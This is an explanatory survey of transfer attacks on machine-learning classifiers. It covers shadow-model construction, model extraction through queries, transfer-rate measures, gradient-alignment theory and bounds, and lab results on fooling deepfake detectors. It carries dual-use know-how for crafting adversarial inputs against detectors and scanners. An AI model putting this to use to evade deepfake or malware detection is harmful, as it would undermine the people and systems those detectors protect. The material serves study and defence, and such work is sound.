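# How adversarial examples transfer from shadow models to production systems, and how the attack is detected

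## What a transfer attack is

A transfer attack uses one machine learning model to find inputs that cause another to make mistakes. The attacker cannot see the parameters of the deployed model (the production model, or target), which are the learned numbers that determine its outputs, so they work on a shadow model whose parameters they can see. Inputs altered to mislead the shadow model often mislead the target too, a property called transferability. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies the method as evasion, in which the attacker changes the inputs to a trained model but not the model or its training data. NIST's real-world cases of evasion come from face recognition, phishing-page detection and malware classification, where someone benefits when the classifier is wrong.

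### Classifier, adversarial example, budget

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A deepfake detector, for instance, classifies a picture of a face as "manipulated" or "authentic" by computing the probability that it is manipulated and comparing that probability with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the probability for a fake portrait is 0.83, the detector classifies the portrait correctly. An attacker might then change the pixel values in a pattern that a viewer would not notice, lowering the probability to 0.31, so that the detector classifies the portrait as authentic. The altered portrait is an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has changed on purpose, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output.

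The perturbation budget is the limit on that change. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) ran attacks of this kind on 60 detectors with a budget of 8/255, which means that no colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, could change by more than 8. If the attacker adds a change δ to the input x, the budget ε caps the absolute value of the largest entry of δ (max |δᵢ| ≤ ε). Some researchers cap the overall length of δ instead.

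Budgets differ between studies. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them at 16/255, twice the budget used in the deepfake study. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) note in *Defense That Attacks* that a larger budget typically raises the success rate and makes the change easier to see. A transfer rate therefore means little without its budget. Altered programs and network traffic must also remain valid, so a numerical cap is not enough for them. NIST cites two studies in which methods developed for images produced infeasible inputs for security classifiers.

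### The three stages

The attacker obtains a shadow model that performs the same task as the target, crafts an input that fools it, and submits that input to the target. MITRE's *Black-Box Transfer*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes the same steps and adds that the shadow model, or set of shadow models, has to be close enough to the target.

The attacker crafts adversarial examples by running an ordinary white-box attack, one that uses full access to the model, on a model of their own. They compute the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer, and its input gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. They then adjust the image in small steps along the gradient to raise the loss, and after each step they trim any change that exceeds the budget.

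Fooling the shadow model is easy, and it is weak evidence that the same images will fool another model. In a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, images crafted with a plain iterative method misled the network they were crafted on 99.6% of the time, but misled a different network, VGG-16, 36.5% of the time. Transfer works better between some pairs of models than others, partly because of gradient alignment, the degree to which the two models' input gradients point the same way.

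The attacker submits the input through a channel the target offers to everyone, such as an upload form or an e-mail attachment, and may never see a reply. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, gives the example of malware whose author must get it past a victim's scanner without first testing it there. An attacker with access to the target's interface can check whether the input worked and then improve the shadow model. According to *Contract And Conquer* (2026), transfer attacks are not guaranteed to succeed on the target, a weakness they generally share with other known black-box methods.

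### Two routes to a shadow model

MITRE's *ATLAS* catalogue (2020) lists three ways to get a shadow model: train one on gathered data, replicate the target through its query interface, or use an existing pre-trained model. For a defender, it is useful to separate replication from the other two, because only replication involves querying the target to get the shadow model.

Model extraction is the replication of a model through queries. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) gave the first practical demonstration of it as a step towards adversarial examples for a remotely hosted neural network. The attacker starts with a small set of inputs, asks the target to label them, and trains a model on the answers. The attacker then generates new inputs in the directions in which that model's output changes, asks the target to label them, and retrains.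 The copy is an approximation because the attacker can't query every possible input. An input with M components, each of which can take K values, has K^M possible versions, so a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades has 256^784. Papernot and colleagues cared more about the copy's decision boundaries, where the predicted class changes, than about its overall accuracy. Measures such as fidelity assess how good the copy is, and a query-pattern detector can inspect the queries used to make it.

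If the attacker trains the shadow model independently or uses published weights, the target's operator has nothing to inspect until the finished input arrives. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) describes a clear example, in which the attacker trains a local classifier on public, labelled traffic data and crafts the altered traffic against it without interacting with the deployed system.

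An attacker who sends no queries may still know a lot about the target. In the traffic study, the attacker knows which features the target uses and trains on matching data. NIST lists both as common assumptions of a "gray-box" attack, in which the attacker has partial knowledge of the target. Suya and colleagues found that in the most studied setting, the attacker cannot query the target but has a shadow model trained on data similar to the target's. They thought it more realistic for an attacker to have plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, and in 2023 they knew of no published attack designed for that situation.

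An attacker can sometimes download a published model instead of training a shadow model. Suya and colleagues caution that good pre-trained models are common for images but may not exist in security-critical fields. MITRE observes that organisations often train an open-source architecture on private data for production, and an attacker who learns which architecture they chose can build a more realistic shadow model.

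An attacker can also combine the two routes in what Suya and colleagues call a hybrid attack. The attacker starts with an existing shadow model, then fine-tunes it using queries to the target or uses it to find a good starting point for a search on the target itself.

### White-box attacks and attacks by repeated query

A white-box attacker knows everything about the target, including its architecture and training data, and can follow its gradient. NIST treats this mainly as a worst case for testing a system. A transfer attacker has full knowledge of only the shadow model and can follow only that model's gradient.

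Query-based attacks are also black-box, but they don't need a shadow model. The attacker submits an input, reads the answer, adjusts the input, and repeats until the answer changes. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per input, according to NIST. An attacker who extracts a shadow model makes the extraction queries once and can then craft any number of inputs offline. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) judge query-based attacks more powerful, and transfer attacks stealthier and cheaper.

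How much an attacker learns from each query depends on what the target returns. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) describes attackers who query the target as limited by a query budget and by the detail of each answer. If a deepfake detector reports its probability, an attacker who sees it fall from 0.83 to 0.79 after a small change knows that the change helped. If the detector reports only the label, the answer is "manipulated" both times and the attacker learns much less. Methods that use the probabilities are called score-based, and methods that use only labels are called decision-based. Many commercial services provide an intermediate level of detail by returning confidence values for a few likely labels. Papernot and colleagues assumed that the target returns only labels, although NIST describes their queries as score-based. The form of the output makes no difference to an attacker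 who trains a shadow model independently and submits once.

Authors disagree on whether extraction followed by transfer counts as a "transfer attack". Awad and colleagues require that the attacker make no queries to the target while generating the example. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise rules out query feedback, and Suya and colleagues use "transfer" and "non-interactive" interchangeably. NIST and MITRE use the term more broadly, to include attacks with shadow models trained on the target's answers. The broader usage is more practical because the attacker crafts and submits the example the same way in both cases, but two "black-box transfer" results can involve very different access to the target.

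### Where the term "shadow model" comes from

The term "shadow model" comes from privacy research. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues wanted to tell whether a given record had been in a model's training data. They trained several shadow models to imitate the target, using data they chose themselves so that they knew which records each one had trained on. They then used the shadow models' outputs to train another model to distinguish responses to records in the training data from responses to new ones.

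Like a transfer attack, that procedure uses a model that the attacker controls and that behaves like one the attacker doesn't control, but nobody crafts a misleading input. The two uses of "shadow model" are close in *ML-Leaks* (2018), where the attacker may build the shadow model for membership inference by model extraction. The privacy sense is still current, for example in *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025).

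Researchers who study adversarial examples mostly call the shadow model a "surrogate". Papernot and colleagues called it a "substitute", MITRE calls it a "proxy", and "source model" is also common. The target is called the "victim" or, if it answers queries, the "oracle".

### What counts as success

An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model f gives the perturbed input x + δ any wrong label, so that f(x + δ) ≠ y, where y is the correct label. A targeted attack succeeds only if f gives the particular wrong label t that the attacker chose, so that f(x + δ) = t. The two conditions are equivalent for a detector with two classes, but not for a road-sign classifier, where an attacker who wants a stop sign labeled as a speed-limit sign has failed if the classifier labels it a yield sign.

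A transfer attack can make the target misclassify images far more often than it makes the target give the attacker's chosen label. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to make models assign randomly chosen labels to photographs from a dataset with 1,000 classes. When they used a standard method with DenseNet-121 as the shadow model and VGG-19 as the target, the target misclassified 48.6% of the images and gave the chosen label for 1.4%. The best targeted variant of their own method raised these figures to 81.2% and 29.0%.

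A commercial image service can return several labels for one picture, so researchers have to decide whether an answer is wrong when the correct label is not ranked first. When Mao and colleagues sent a picture of a baseball to Amazon's service, it returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%.

### The transfer rate and its denominators

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the shadow model that also fool the target, though researchers disagree on which denominator to use. Suppose an attacker starts with 100 inputs, of which the target classifies 95 correctly. The attacker alters those 95, and 76 of them then fool the shadow model, which had classified all 76 correctly before the change. Of those 76, 38 also fool the target. The 19 that fail to fool the shadow model also fail to fool the target, and the target still misclassifies the other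 5 of the original 100 inputs.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Target fooled, among inputs that fooled the shadow model | 38 / 76 | 50% |
| Target fooled, among inputs it first got right | 38 / 95 | 40% |
| Target's raw error on all altered inputs | (38 + 5) / 100 | 43% |

The 50% isolates transfer from everything else. *LOTOS* (2024) and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) define the rate this way, as a conditional probability. With s for the shadow model and x′ for the altered input, it is

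P[ f(x′) ≠ y | s(x) = f(x) = y and s(x′) ≠ y ].

An input is counted only if both models got the clean version right and the alteration fooled the shadow model. Some researchers instead use the joint probability, which here would be 38 out of 100. That figure drops if either model is inaccurate or the crafting method is weak on the shadow model, even when transfer has not changed.

Mamede and colleagues get the 40% by dividing by the number of inputs that the target got right before the attack. They do this to separate the failures an attack causes from the errors a detector was already making, so that detectors of unequal accuracy can be compared. The 40% applies to an attacker who submits every input. A more careful attacker would try each input on the shadow model first, submit only the 76 that worked, and see half of them succeed against the target.

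Raw error counts as successes five mistakes that the target would have made anyway. Wang and colleagues calculate their success rate this way, dividing wrong answers by all adversarial examples. Awad and colleagues report the complement, the target's remaining accuracy, which is 57% in the example. The distortion is small if the target is normally right 95% of the time, but a target that is right 70% of the time has a raw error of 30% before any attack. Researchers can remove the distortion by discarding inputs that the target misclassifies before they are altered. Inkawhich and colleagues did this by keeping only images that both models had classified correctly, but they did not require that the alteration fool the shadow model.

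The choice of denominator hardly matters when almost every altered input fools the model it was crafted on. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tuned their attacks to achieve this when they compared models trained with the same technique. With attacks tuned this way, the 76 in the example would rise almost to 95, and dividing by either number would give nearly the same rate.

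## Theory of why an input made for one model can fool another

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives a formula for how much an input crafted on a shadow model raises the target's loss. The increase depends largely on how closely the two models' gradients align. The formula assumes the loss is linear near the original input, which is only approximately true, and later researchers accounted for the error by proving upper and lower bounds on transfer. None of this work lets an attacker calculate a success rate in advance for a target they cannot inspect.

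### Deriving the loss increase

Demontis and colleagues measure transfer by the target's loss on the altered input, instead of counting errors. Write ℓ_f(x) for the target's loss on an input x with its correct label, and ℓ_s(x) for the shadow model's loss. If the attacker adds a change δ, transfer is

T = ℓ_f(x + δ).

The next step is to linearise the loss, which means replacing the curved function with a straight line that has the same slope at x. If g_f is the target's input gradient at x, then

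ℓ_f(x + δ) ≈ ℓ_f(x) + δ · g_f.

The dot product δ · g_f multiplies the change in each feature by the rate at which the target's loss changes with that feature, and adds the products.

The attacker does not know g_f, so they choose δ with the shadow model's gradient, g_s. Suppose that the budget ε caps the overall length of δ. The change that raises the linearised loss of the shadow model the most spends the whole budget in the direction of g_s:

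δ = ε g_s / ‖g_s‖,

where ‖g_s‖ is the length of the gradient. Putting this δ into the target's linearised loss gives the increase

Δℓ = ε (g_s · g_f) / ‖g_s‖ = ε × ‖g_f‖ × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The loss increase is therefore the budget times the target's gradient size times the gradient alignment. The length of the shadow model's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, a transfer attack can at best match a direct attack that uses g_f itself, which adds ε‖g_f‖.

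### A worked example

Suppose a target model has two features and an input gradient of (3, 4), and the attacker has a budget of 0.1. The gradient's length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so a direct attack adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.50 to the loss.

| Gradient the attacker follows | Change to the input | Alignment with (3, 4) | Change in the target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), a direct attack | (0.06, 0.08) | 1 | +0.50 |
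| (4, 3) | (0.08, 0.06) | 0.96 | +0.48 |
| (4, −3) | (0.08, −0.06) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | (−0.06, −0.08) | −1 | −0.50 |

In the third row, the first feature raises the loss by 0.08 × 3 = 0.24 and the second lowers it by 0.06 × 4 = 0.24, so the attack has no effect. In the last row, the attack makes the target more confident in the correct label.

An increase of 0.48 fools the target only if the input was already close enough to the decision boundary. With two classes and the usual logarithmic loss, the label flips when the loss passes 0.69. A loss of 0.30 must therefore rise by 0.39, which in this example requires an alignment of at least 0.78.

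The cosine is an exact measure of alignment only when the budget caps the overall length of the change. Many image studies instead cap the largest change to any one feature. The best change then moves every feature by the full 0.1, up or down according to the sign of the shadow model's gradient. A shadow gradient of (4, 3) does as well as a direct attack, raising the target's loss by 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.70, because its signs match those of the target's gradient. A shadow gradient of (4, −3) lowers the target's loss by 0.10.

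### Gradient size, gradient alignment and loss variance

The size of the target's gradient, ‖g_f‖, depends only on the target and limits how effective an attack from any shadow model can be. Demontis and colleagues tested this on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each shadow model on a different 5,900, with no queries to the target. For each of five learning methods, they compared a complex version with a simpler, more strongly regularised one, meaning that its training penalised complexity more. The simpler version always had smaller gradients and resisted direct attacks better. The comparison only works within one learning method, because a logistic classifier had the largest gradients of all but was not the most vulnerable model.

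Gradient alignment, cos θ, depends on both the shadow model and the target. Demontis and colleagues averaged it over unaltered test images for every combination of the two. Where alignment was higher, the change crafted on the shadow model was more similar to the one crafted on the target, and the transfer attack's error rate was closer to that of a direct attack. Both correlations were statistically significant. Measuring alignment is quick because it doesn't require running an attack, but it does require the target's gradients. An operator can therefore check their own model against public models that an attacker might use, but an attacker without access to the target's gradients can't do the same.

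The variance of the shadow model's loss measures how much that loss depends on the particular training set. If D stands for a training set drawn at random from the same source, the variance at an input x is

V(x) = E_D[ℓ_s(x)²] − (E_D[ℓ_s(x)])².

Suppose an attacker trains a shadow model three times on different samples, and its loss on one input is 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The variance is about 0.007. If the losses are instead 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8, the variance is about 0.43, and a loss peak that the attacker finds on one model may not exist on the next, let alone on the target.

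Variance matters, even though it does not appear in the formula for Δℓ, because real attacks take many steps and can end on a peak that only one model has. The evidence for its effect is less general. In the evasion tests, shadow models with high variance transferred worse on average. In tests of poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data, variance mattered less than alignment, and for one family of models more variance even helped.

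### How many directions two models share

An attacker does not need to match the target's gradient closely if the input is easy to push over the boundary. In the worked example, an input that needs an increase of only 0.10 is misclassified when moved in any direction with an alignment of at least 0.2. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues proved in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) that up to 1/a² mutually perpendicular directions, rounded down, can each have an alignment of at least a, as long as the model has that many features. For a = 0.2, that is 25 directions.

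They used this result to estimate how many adversarial directions two real models share. For each image of a digit, they built as many perpendicular changes as they could around the gradient of one fully connected network, then tried each change on a second, deeper one. On average, 44.28 changes fooled the first network and 24.87 of those also fooled the second, so the shared directions span about 25 dimensions. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. This supports the linear picture, because there would be little reason to expect mixtures to work if the loss were strongly curved.

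The allowed changes were large, with a length of up to 5, which on a 28-by-28 image is equivalent to shifting every pixel by about 18% of the brightness range. The estimate also varies with the type of network. For two convolutional networks, which process an image in small overlapping patches, Tramèr and colleagues found on average 15.18 directions on the first network, only 2.24 of which transferred.

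Shared directions suggest that the two models' decision boundaries lie close together, and the researchers also measured the distance between them. For a pair of neural networks, an adversarial change had to be about 1.64 long to cross the first model's boundary, and the second model's boundary was on average another 0.32 away. When the second model had been through adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with correct labels), the gap grew to 0.63. The total of 2.27 was still well under the attack's limit of 5. An attacker who goes modestly past the shadow model's boundary will therefore often cross the target's as well.

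This closeness comes partly from the data. Tramèr and colleagues took images of 3s and 7s and moved each one towards the average image of the other class, without using any model. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. They proved that such a shift must fool any reasonably accurate model whose internal features roughly preserve the direction between the two averages. The convolutional network did not meet this condition but was still fooled by some of the shifted images.

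Two models can both be accurate and vulnerable without sharing adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a linear model and a quadratic model trained to tell 3s from 7s. Attacks had transferred between the two more than 60% of the time. The researchers then changed two pixels in the centre of every image to have the same sign in a 7 and opposite signs in a 3, a clue that a quadratic model can rely on completely but a linear model cannot use. After retraining, both models were still easy to fool, but the changes that fooled one no longer fooled the other. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) groups this work with two later studies that also attribute failed transfer to a mismatch in the models' internal geometry, such as weakly correlated features.

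### Where the linear approximation fails

The straight-line approximation gets worse as the loss curves more. A model is β-smooth if its gradients at any two points differ by at most β times the distance between the points. For a β-smooth target, the linearised loss is wrong by at most βε²/2. With the budget of 0.1 from the worked example, the error is at most 0.005 if β is 1, but it can reach 0.50 if β is 100. A step along the shadow gradient (4, −3), which the formula predicts will not change the target's loss, could then raise it by as much as the formula predicts for a direct attack.

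Adversarial inputs tend to lie where this error is large. *SORA* (2026) cites earlier work showing that curvature is high in adversarial directions. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) tracked the gradient at each step of an attack on a normally trained model. Successive gradients were moderately aligned at the start and less aligned as the attack went on, so the gradient at the original input describes the whole path poorly.

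In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) found that where alignment is measured matters for individual images. They ran a ten-step attack on eight pairs of shadow model and target, with and without randomly resizing the image at each step, and looked at which images' outcomes changed when they added the resizing. Alignment at the unaltered image had no detectable link with these changes in any pair. Alignment averaged along the attack's path had a link in all eight, but the typical correlation was 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. This suggests that alignment at the unaltered image is a poor guide to whether a particular image will transfer. It does not contradict the finding by Demontis and colleagues that average alignment distinguishes good pairs of models from bad ones, because the test concerns only one modification to an attack.

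In some poisoning tests by Demontis and colleagues, an attack crafted on a shadow model did more harm than a direct attack on the target. This result also falls outside the formula, because with a linear loss it would require a cosine greater than 1, which is impossible. Their explanation is that a smoother shadow model can lead the attacker to a better peak of the target's loss than the target's own uneven gradients do.

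Random forests combine many decision trees and have no useful gradient, but small changes crafted on other models still fooled them in the digit tests. One tree labelled an image an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. In a malware test where the attacker could alter only a few features, random forests were much harder to fool, because the attack was unlikely to alter at least one feature in every tree.

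### Upper and lower bounds

*TRS* (2021) replaces the approximation with inequalities that include curvature. They apply to the joint probability of transfer, which was 38 out of 100 in the previous section's example. The upper bound for an untargeted attack is

P(transfer) ≤ (L_s + L_f) / [ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε²].

L_s and L_f are the two models' average losses on ordinary data, and ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model gives to any wrong label on any genuine input. B is a cap on the size of both models' gradients, and S_max is the highest gradient alignment on any input. The theorem holds only if the budget is small enough to keep the denominator above zero.

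The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the two gradients. A single change has to raise both losses, and the best compromise points halfway between the gradients. When the gradients are perpendicular, this direction has an alignment of about 0.71 with each.

Smoothness affects the bound through the term βε². Suppose the average losses add up to 0.1, ℓ_min is 3, B is 5 and the budget ε is 0.25. With β = 1, at most 12% of inputs can transfer if the gradients are perpendicular everywhere, and at most 23% if they are fully aligned somewhere. With less smooth models, at β = 10, the limit for perpendicular gradients rises to 41%. For aligned gradients the denominator becomes negative, so the bound sets no limit. Perpendicular gradients therefore restrict transfer only between models that are also smooth. Two rough decision boundaries can run very close together even if the gradients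 are perpendicular almost everywhere.

The lower bound is

P(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (η_s + η_f) − [ε(1 + α) − c_s(1 − α)] / (ε − c_f) − [ε(1 − α) / (ε − c_f)] × √(2 − 2S_min).

Here 1 − α is the rate at which the attack fools the shadow model, and η_s and η_f are the models' error rates on ordinary inputs. The terms c_s and c_f are estimates of how far an input must move along the gradient before the model misclassifies it, with an allowance of βε²/2 for curvature. The term c_s is the shortest such distance over all inputs for the shadow model, and c_f is the longest for the target. S_min is the lowest alignment on any input, and the last term is zero if S_min equals 1. The bound is the success rate on the shadow model minus the two error rates, a term for the distances to the two boundaries, and a penalty for misalignment.

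*TRS* concludes that both bounds rise with alignment, and that smoother models bring the two bounds closer together. To test this in practice, the researchers trained ensembles, which are groups of models that classify an input jointly, and pushed the members' gradients towards being perpendicular. On handwritten digits, an ensemble trained this way classified 0.0% of images correctly under a 50-step white-box attack with a budget of 0.1. When the members were also trained to be smooth, the figure was 93.0%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the ensembles classified 0.0% correctly without smoothness training and 50.5% with it, at a budget of 0.01.

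The gap is large, but it is indirect evidence of transfer. The test measures direct attacks on whole ensembles, and smoothing also protects each member by shrinking its gradients, whether or not attacks transfer between members.

### Why the bounds do not predict a rate

To calculate a transfer rate from these bounds, an attacker would need the target's error rate, average loss, gradient cap and curvature, as well as its alignment with the shadow model. Most of these are unavailable without the target's parameters. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, note that alignment is hard for an attacker to optimise directly because it depends on the unknown target. They also found that stronger adversarial training made a shadow model smoother but less aligned with its targets.

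Even someone who could see both models would learn little about the rate from the bounds, which depend on the worst case over all inputs. If either model confidently misclassifies one genuine input, its loss for the wrong label is close to zero. ℓ_min then falls close to zero too, and the upper bound no longer applies for any useful budget. Many neural networks also use ReLU units, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, so strictly speaking they have no finite β.

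The lower bound has a more basic weakness. When the shadow model is an exact copy of the target, every input that fools one also fools the other, yet the bound is zero or negative. This happens because the shortest distance c_s cannot exceed the longest distance c_f, so the third term is at least 1 − α and cancels the first. The bound is useful for identifying what affects transfer, but it can be far below the true rate.

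Later versions relax some of the assumptions. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* gives each model its own smoothness and gradient cap, and Zhang and colleagues replace β with the curvature at actual data points, which is never larger than β. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) instead bounds the target's loss by the sum of the shadow model's loss, a term for how sharply that loss varies nearby, and the largest gap between the two models' losses in the neighbourhood. An attacker can calculate the first two terms on their own machine but still needs the target to calculate the third.

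### What a guarantee would require

An ordinary transfer attack, made without querying the target, is not guaranteed to work. The example with the two altered pixels shows why no general guarantee is possible, since an attack can fail to transfer even when both models are highly accurate and vulnerable. Any guarantee requires a further assumption about the target or some access to it.

A theorem in *TRS* gives a lower bound on how often an attack transfers between two models, each with two classes and an error rate of at most e. It assumes that the attack's altered inputs are distributed almost like ordinary ones, so that the probability of any event differs by at most ρ. If the attack fools the shadow model with probability p, it fools the target with probability at least p − 2e − ρ. *TRS* presents this as a reason to expect transfer in practice, but the bound is uninformative for true adversarial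 examples, where the change leaves the correct label as it was. A model with an error rate of at most e on ordinary inputs can be wrong on at most e + ρ of inputs distributed this way, so p is at most e + ρ and the bound is at most −e.

*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) defines a discrepancy for each model in a population and assumes that the average discrepancy is at most κ. For an attack with an "ideal target margin" of m, the share of models that give the attacker's chosen label is then at least 1 − 2κ/m². With m = 0.5, this lower bound is 80% when κ = 0.025 and zero when κ = 0.125. The guarantee applies to a model drawn at random from the population, so an attacker targeting a particular production model would have to assume that it belongs to the population and is typical of it.

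*Contract And Conquer* gives a guarantee for one target and one input. Its central lemma is that the method finds an adversarial example for the target within a fixed number of rounds. This limit grows with the logarithm of the budget times the steepness of the shadow model, divided by the confidence margin with which the shadow model reproduces the target's answers.

The lemma assumes that the attacker has much more access to the target than in an ordinary transfer attack. The attacker must be able to query the target repeatedly with inputs of their choice and receive at least a label each time. The lemma also assumes that the shadow model matches every answer collected so far by a fixed margin, that its gradients stay below a cap, and that the attack on the shadow model succeeds in every round.

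The lemma relies heavily on the last assumption. Some targets have no adversarial example within the budget around a given input, and for these at least one of the assumptions must eventually fail. *Contract And Conquer* argues that an attacker can check the assumptions in practice, but they can do so only as the attack proceeds, so they cannot use the lemma to establish beforehand that an attack on a given target will succeed.

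In the experiments, the method succeeded on all 100 ImageNet photographs tested against a ResNet-50 network that returned only labels, using about 488 queries per photograph. Four configurations of other query-based methods, none with a guarantee, also succeeded on all 100, but they used slightly more queries and needed larger changes to the photographs. The largest change to any colour value in a photograph averaged 0.153 on a scale from 0 to 1, above the initial search radius of 0.125.

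Tramèr and colleagues point to another route, in which the attacker uses queries to extract an approximation of the target. If the approximation is close enough, any target that is vulnerable to a direct attack is also vulnerable to transfer. The approximation's gradients must also be close to the target's, and a copy that gives the same labels does not necessarily have the same gradients.

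## Laboratory comparisons of shadow models

Theory identifies what affects transfer but does not give a rate, so researchers measure it. In the laboratory they have access to both models, so they can choose what the shadow model and the target have in common. They then craft adversarial examples on the shadow model, without first querying the target, and count how many also work on the target.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

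Mamede and colleagues trained 60 deepfake detectors, one for each combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. Of the backbones, the networks that extract features from the image, three were convolutional networks and three were transformers, which relate every patch of an image to every other patch. Each backbone had first learned either to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet or to recognise faces. The researchers then trained it on one of four kinds of fake (swapped, re-enacted, wholly synthetic or edited faces) or on all four together.

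The researchers used two attacks to alter 2,000 fake images against each of 60 detectors, then tested the altered images on the other 59. This gave 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs of shadow model and target for each attack. AutoAttack, a standard set of methods, searches for any change within the allowed limit that fools the shadow model. CW-EOT searches for a change that still works after small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise. Both attacks fooled the shadow model more than 99% of the time on average, so low transfer was not due to the attacks failing on the shadow model.

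Two detectors with the same backbone may also have the same pretraining, so comparing averages could attribute the effect of pretraining to the backbone. To isolate the backbone's effect, Mamede and colleagues fixed the pretraining and training data of both models and compared pairs with the same backbone to pairs with different ones. They averaged the differences over 90 combinations, then did the same for the other properties. The table gives the rise in transfer, in percentage points, when the two models share a property.

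| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Architecture family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

All eight effects were statistically significant, but their order depends on the attack. Mamede and colleagues suggest that models with the same backbone have similar local sensitivities, while models trained on the same data learn the same cues. AutoAttack would then depend more on the sensitivities and CW-EOT more on the cues. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure gradients or internal features to check it.

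The pretraining result matters most in practice because companies often start from public weights that an attacker can also download, and fine-tuning evidently does not remove their weaknesses.

Overlap in training data did not always help attacks transfer. Under CW-EOT, transfer rates were 24% to 34% between detectors trained on all four kinds of fake and detectors trained on swapped, re-enacted or synthetic faces. The rates were only 13% to 14% with detectors trained on edited faces, although the full training set also included edited faces.

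No group of detectors was consistently a better source of adversarial examples than another. Transfer between transformers and convolutional networks did not differ significantly by direction, and neither did transfer between detectors with the two kinds of pretraining. A good shadow model is therefore one that matches the target, and there may be no best choice for all targets.

The order of the largest effects stayed the same when the researchers left out any one backbone or training set. However, they trained each detector only once, so they could not tell how much transfer varies between training runs of the same design. Many detectors were also mediocre on kinds of fakes they had not trained on. Given a random fake and a random genuine image from the full mixture, the average detector scored the fake higher 75.3% of the time, compared with 93.1% when the fake was of the kind it had trained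 on.

### Why an average hides weak spots

Averaged over all possible shadow models, AutoAttack fooled a target on 7.21% of the fakes that the target had first classified correctly, and CW-EOT on 19.52%. These averages can understate the risk to the detectors, because different shadow models fool a target on different images. If ten shadow models each fool the target on a different tenth of the images, the average transfer rate is only 10%, but every image has a version that fools the target.

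Mamede and colleagues therefore also counted a fake as a success if at least one shadow model produced a version that fooled the target. With both attacks and all 59 other detectors available, the average success rate was 96.37%, and the most resistant target still failed on 63.06% of its fakes. They then excluded every shadow model that had the target's backbone or had trained on all of the target's fakes. AutoAttack's success rate fell to 29.71%, but CW-EOT still reached 62.59%, and the two together reached 64.48%. They did not exclude shadow models that shared the target's pretraining, which may be one reason CW-EOT's success rate stayed high.

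These figures are upper limits for an attacker who submits each fake only once, because that attacker cannot know which version will work. An attacker who could submit every version would reach them, but under the stricter rule that means submitting 60 or 80 versions of each image, depending on the target's training data. An operator who blocks repeated near-identical uploads therefore removes much of the advantage.

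### Three answers on robust shadow models

An attacker who cannot match the target's backbone or data can still choose how to train the shadow model. One option is adversarial training, which makes a model robust, meaning harder to fool directly. Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training also produces a better shadow model.

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2023 for giving shadow models a small amount of adversarial training. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using steadily larger adversarial perturbations, and then used the networks to attack normally trained targets. As the perturbations grew, transfer rose, peaked and then fell. They attribute this to the shadow model gaining most of its smoothness at small perturbation sizes, while its gradient alignment with the target keeps falling as the size increases. They think alignment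 declines because adversarial training shifts the training data away from ordinary images.

Other ways of shifting the data also reduced transfer. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another, cut transfer to a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 from 79.9% to 19.5% at the stronger of two settings and an attack budget of 8/255.

Awad and colleagues concluded in December 2025 that robust models are better sources in general. They used four small architectures as shadow models and eight larger ones as targets, each in a standard and a robust version. They altered 2,000 ImageNet photographs at a budget of 16/255 and reported the targets' remaining accuracy. Because robust targets make more mistakes on unaltered photographs, the last column of the table divides the loss of accuracy by the original accuracy.

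| Shadow model → target | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust → robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |
| Standard → robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Robust → standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Standard → standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |

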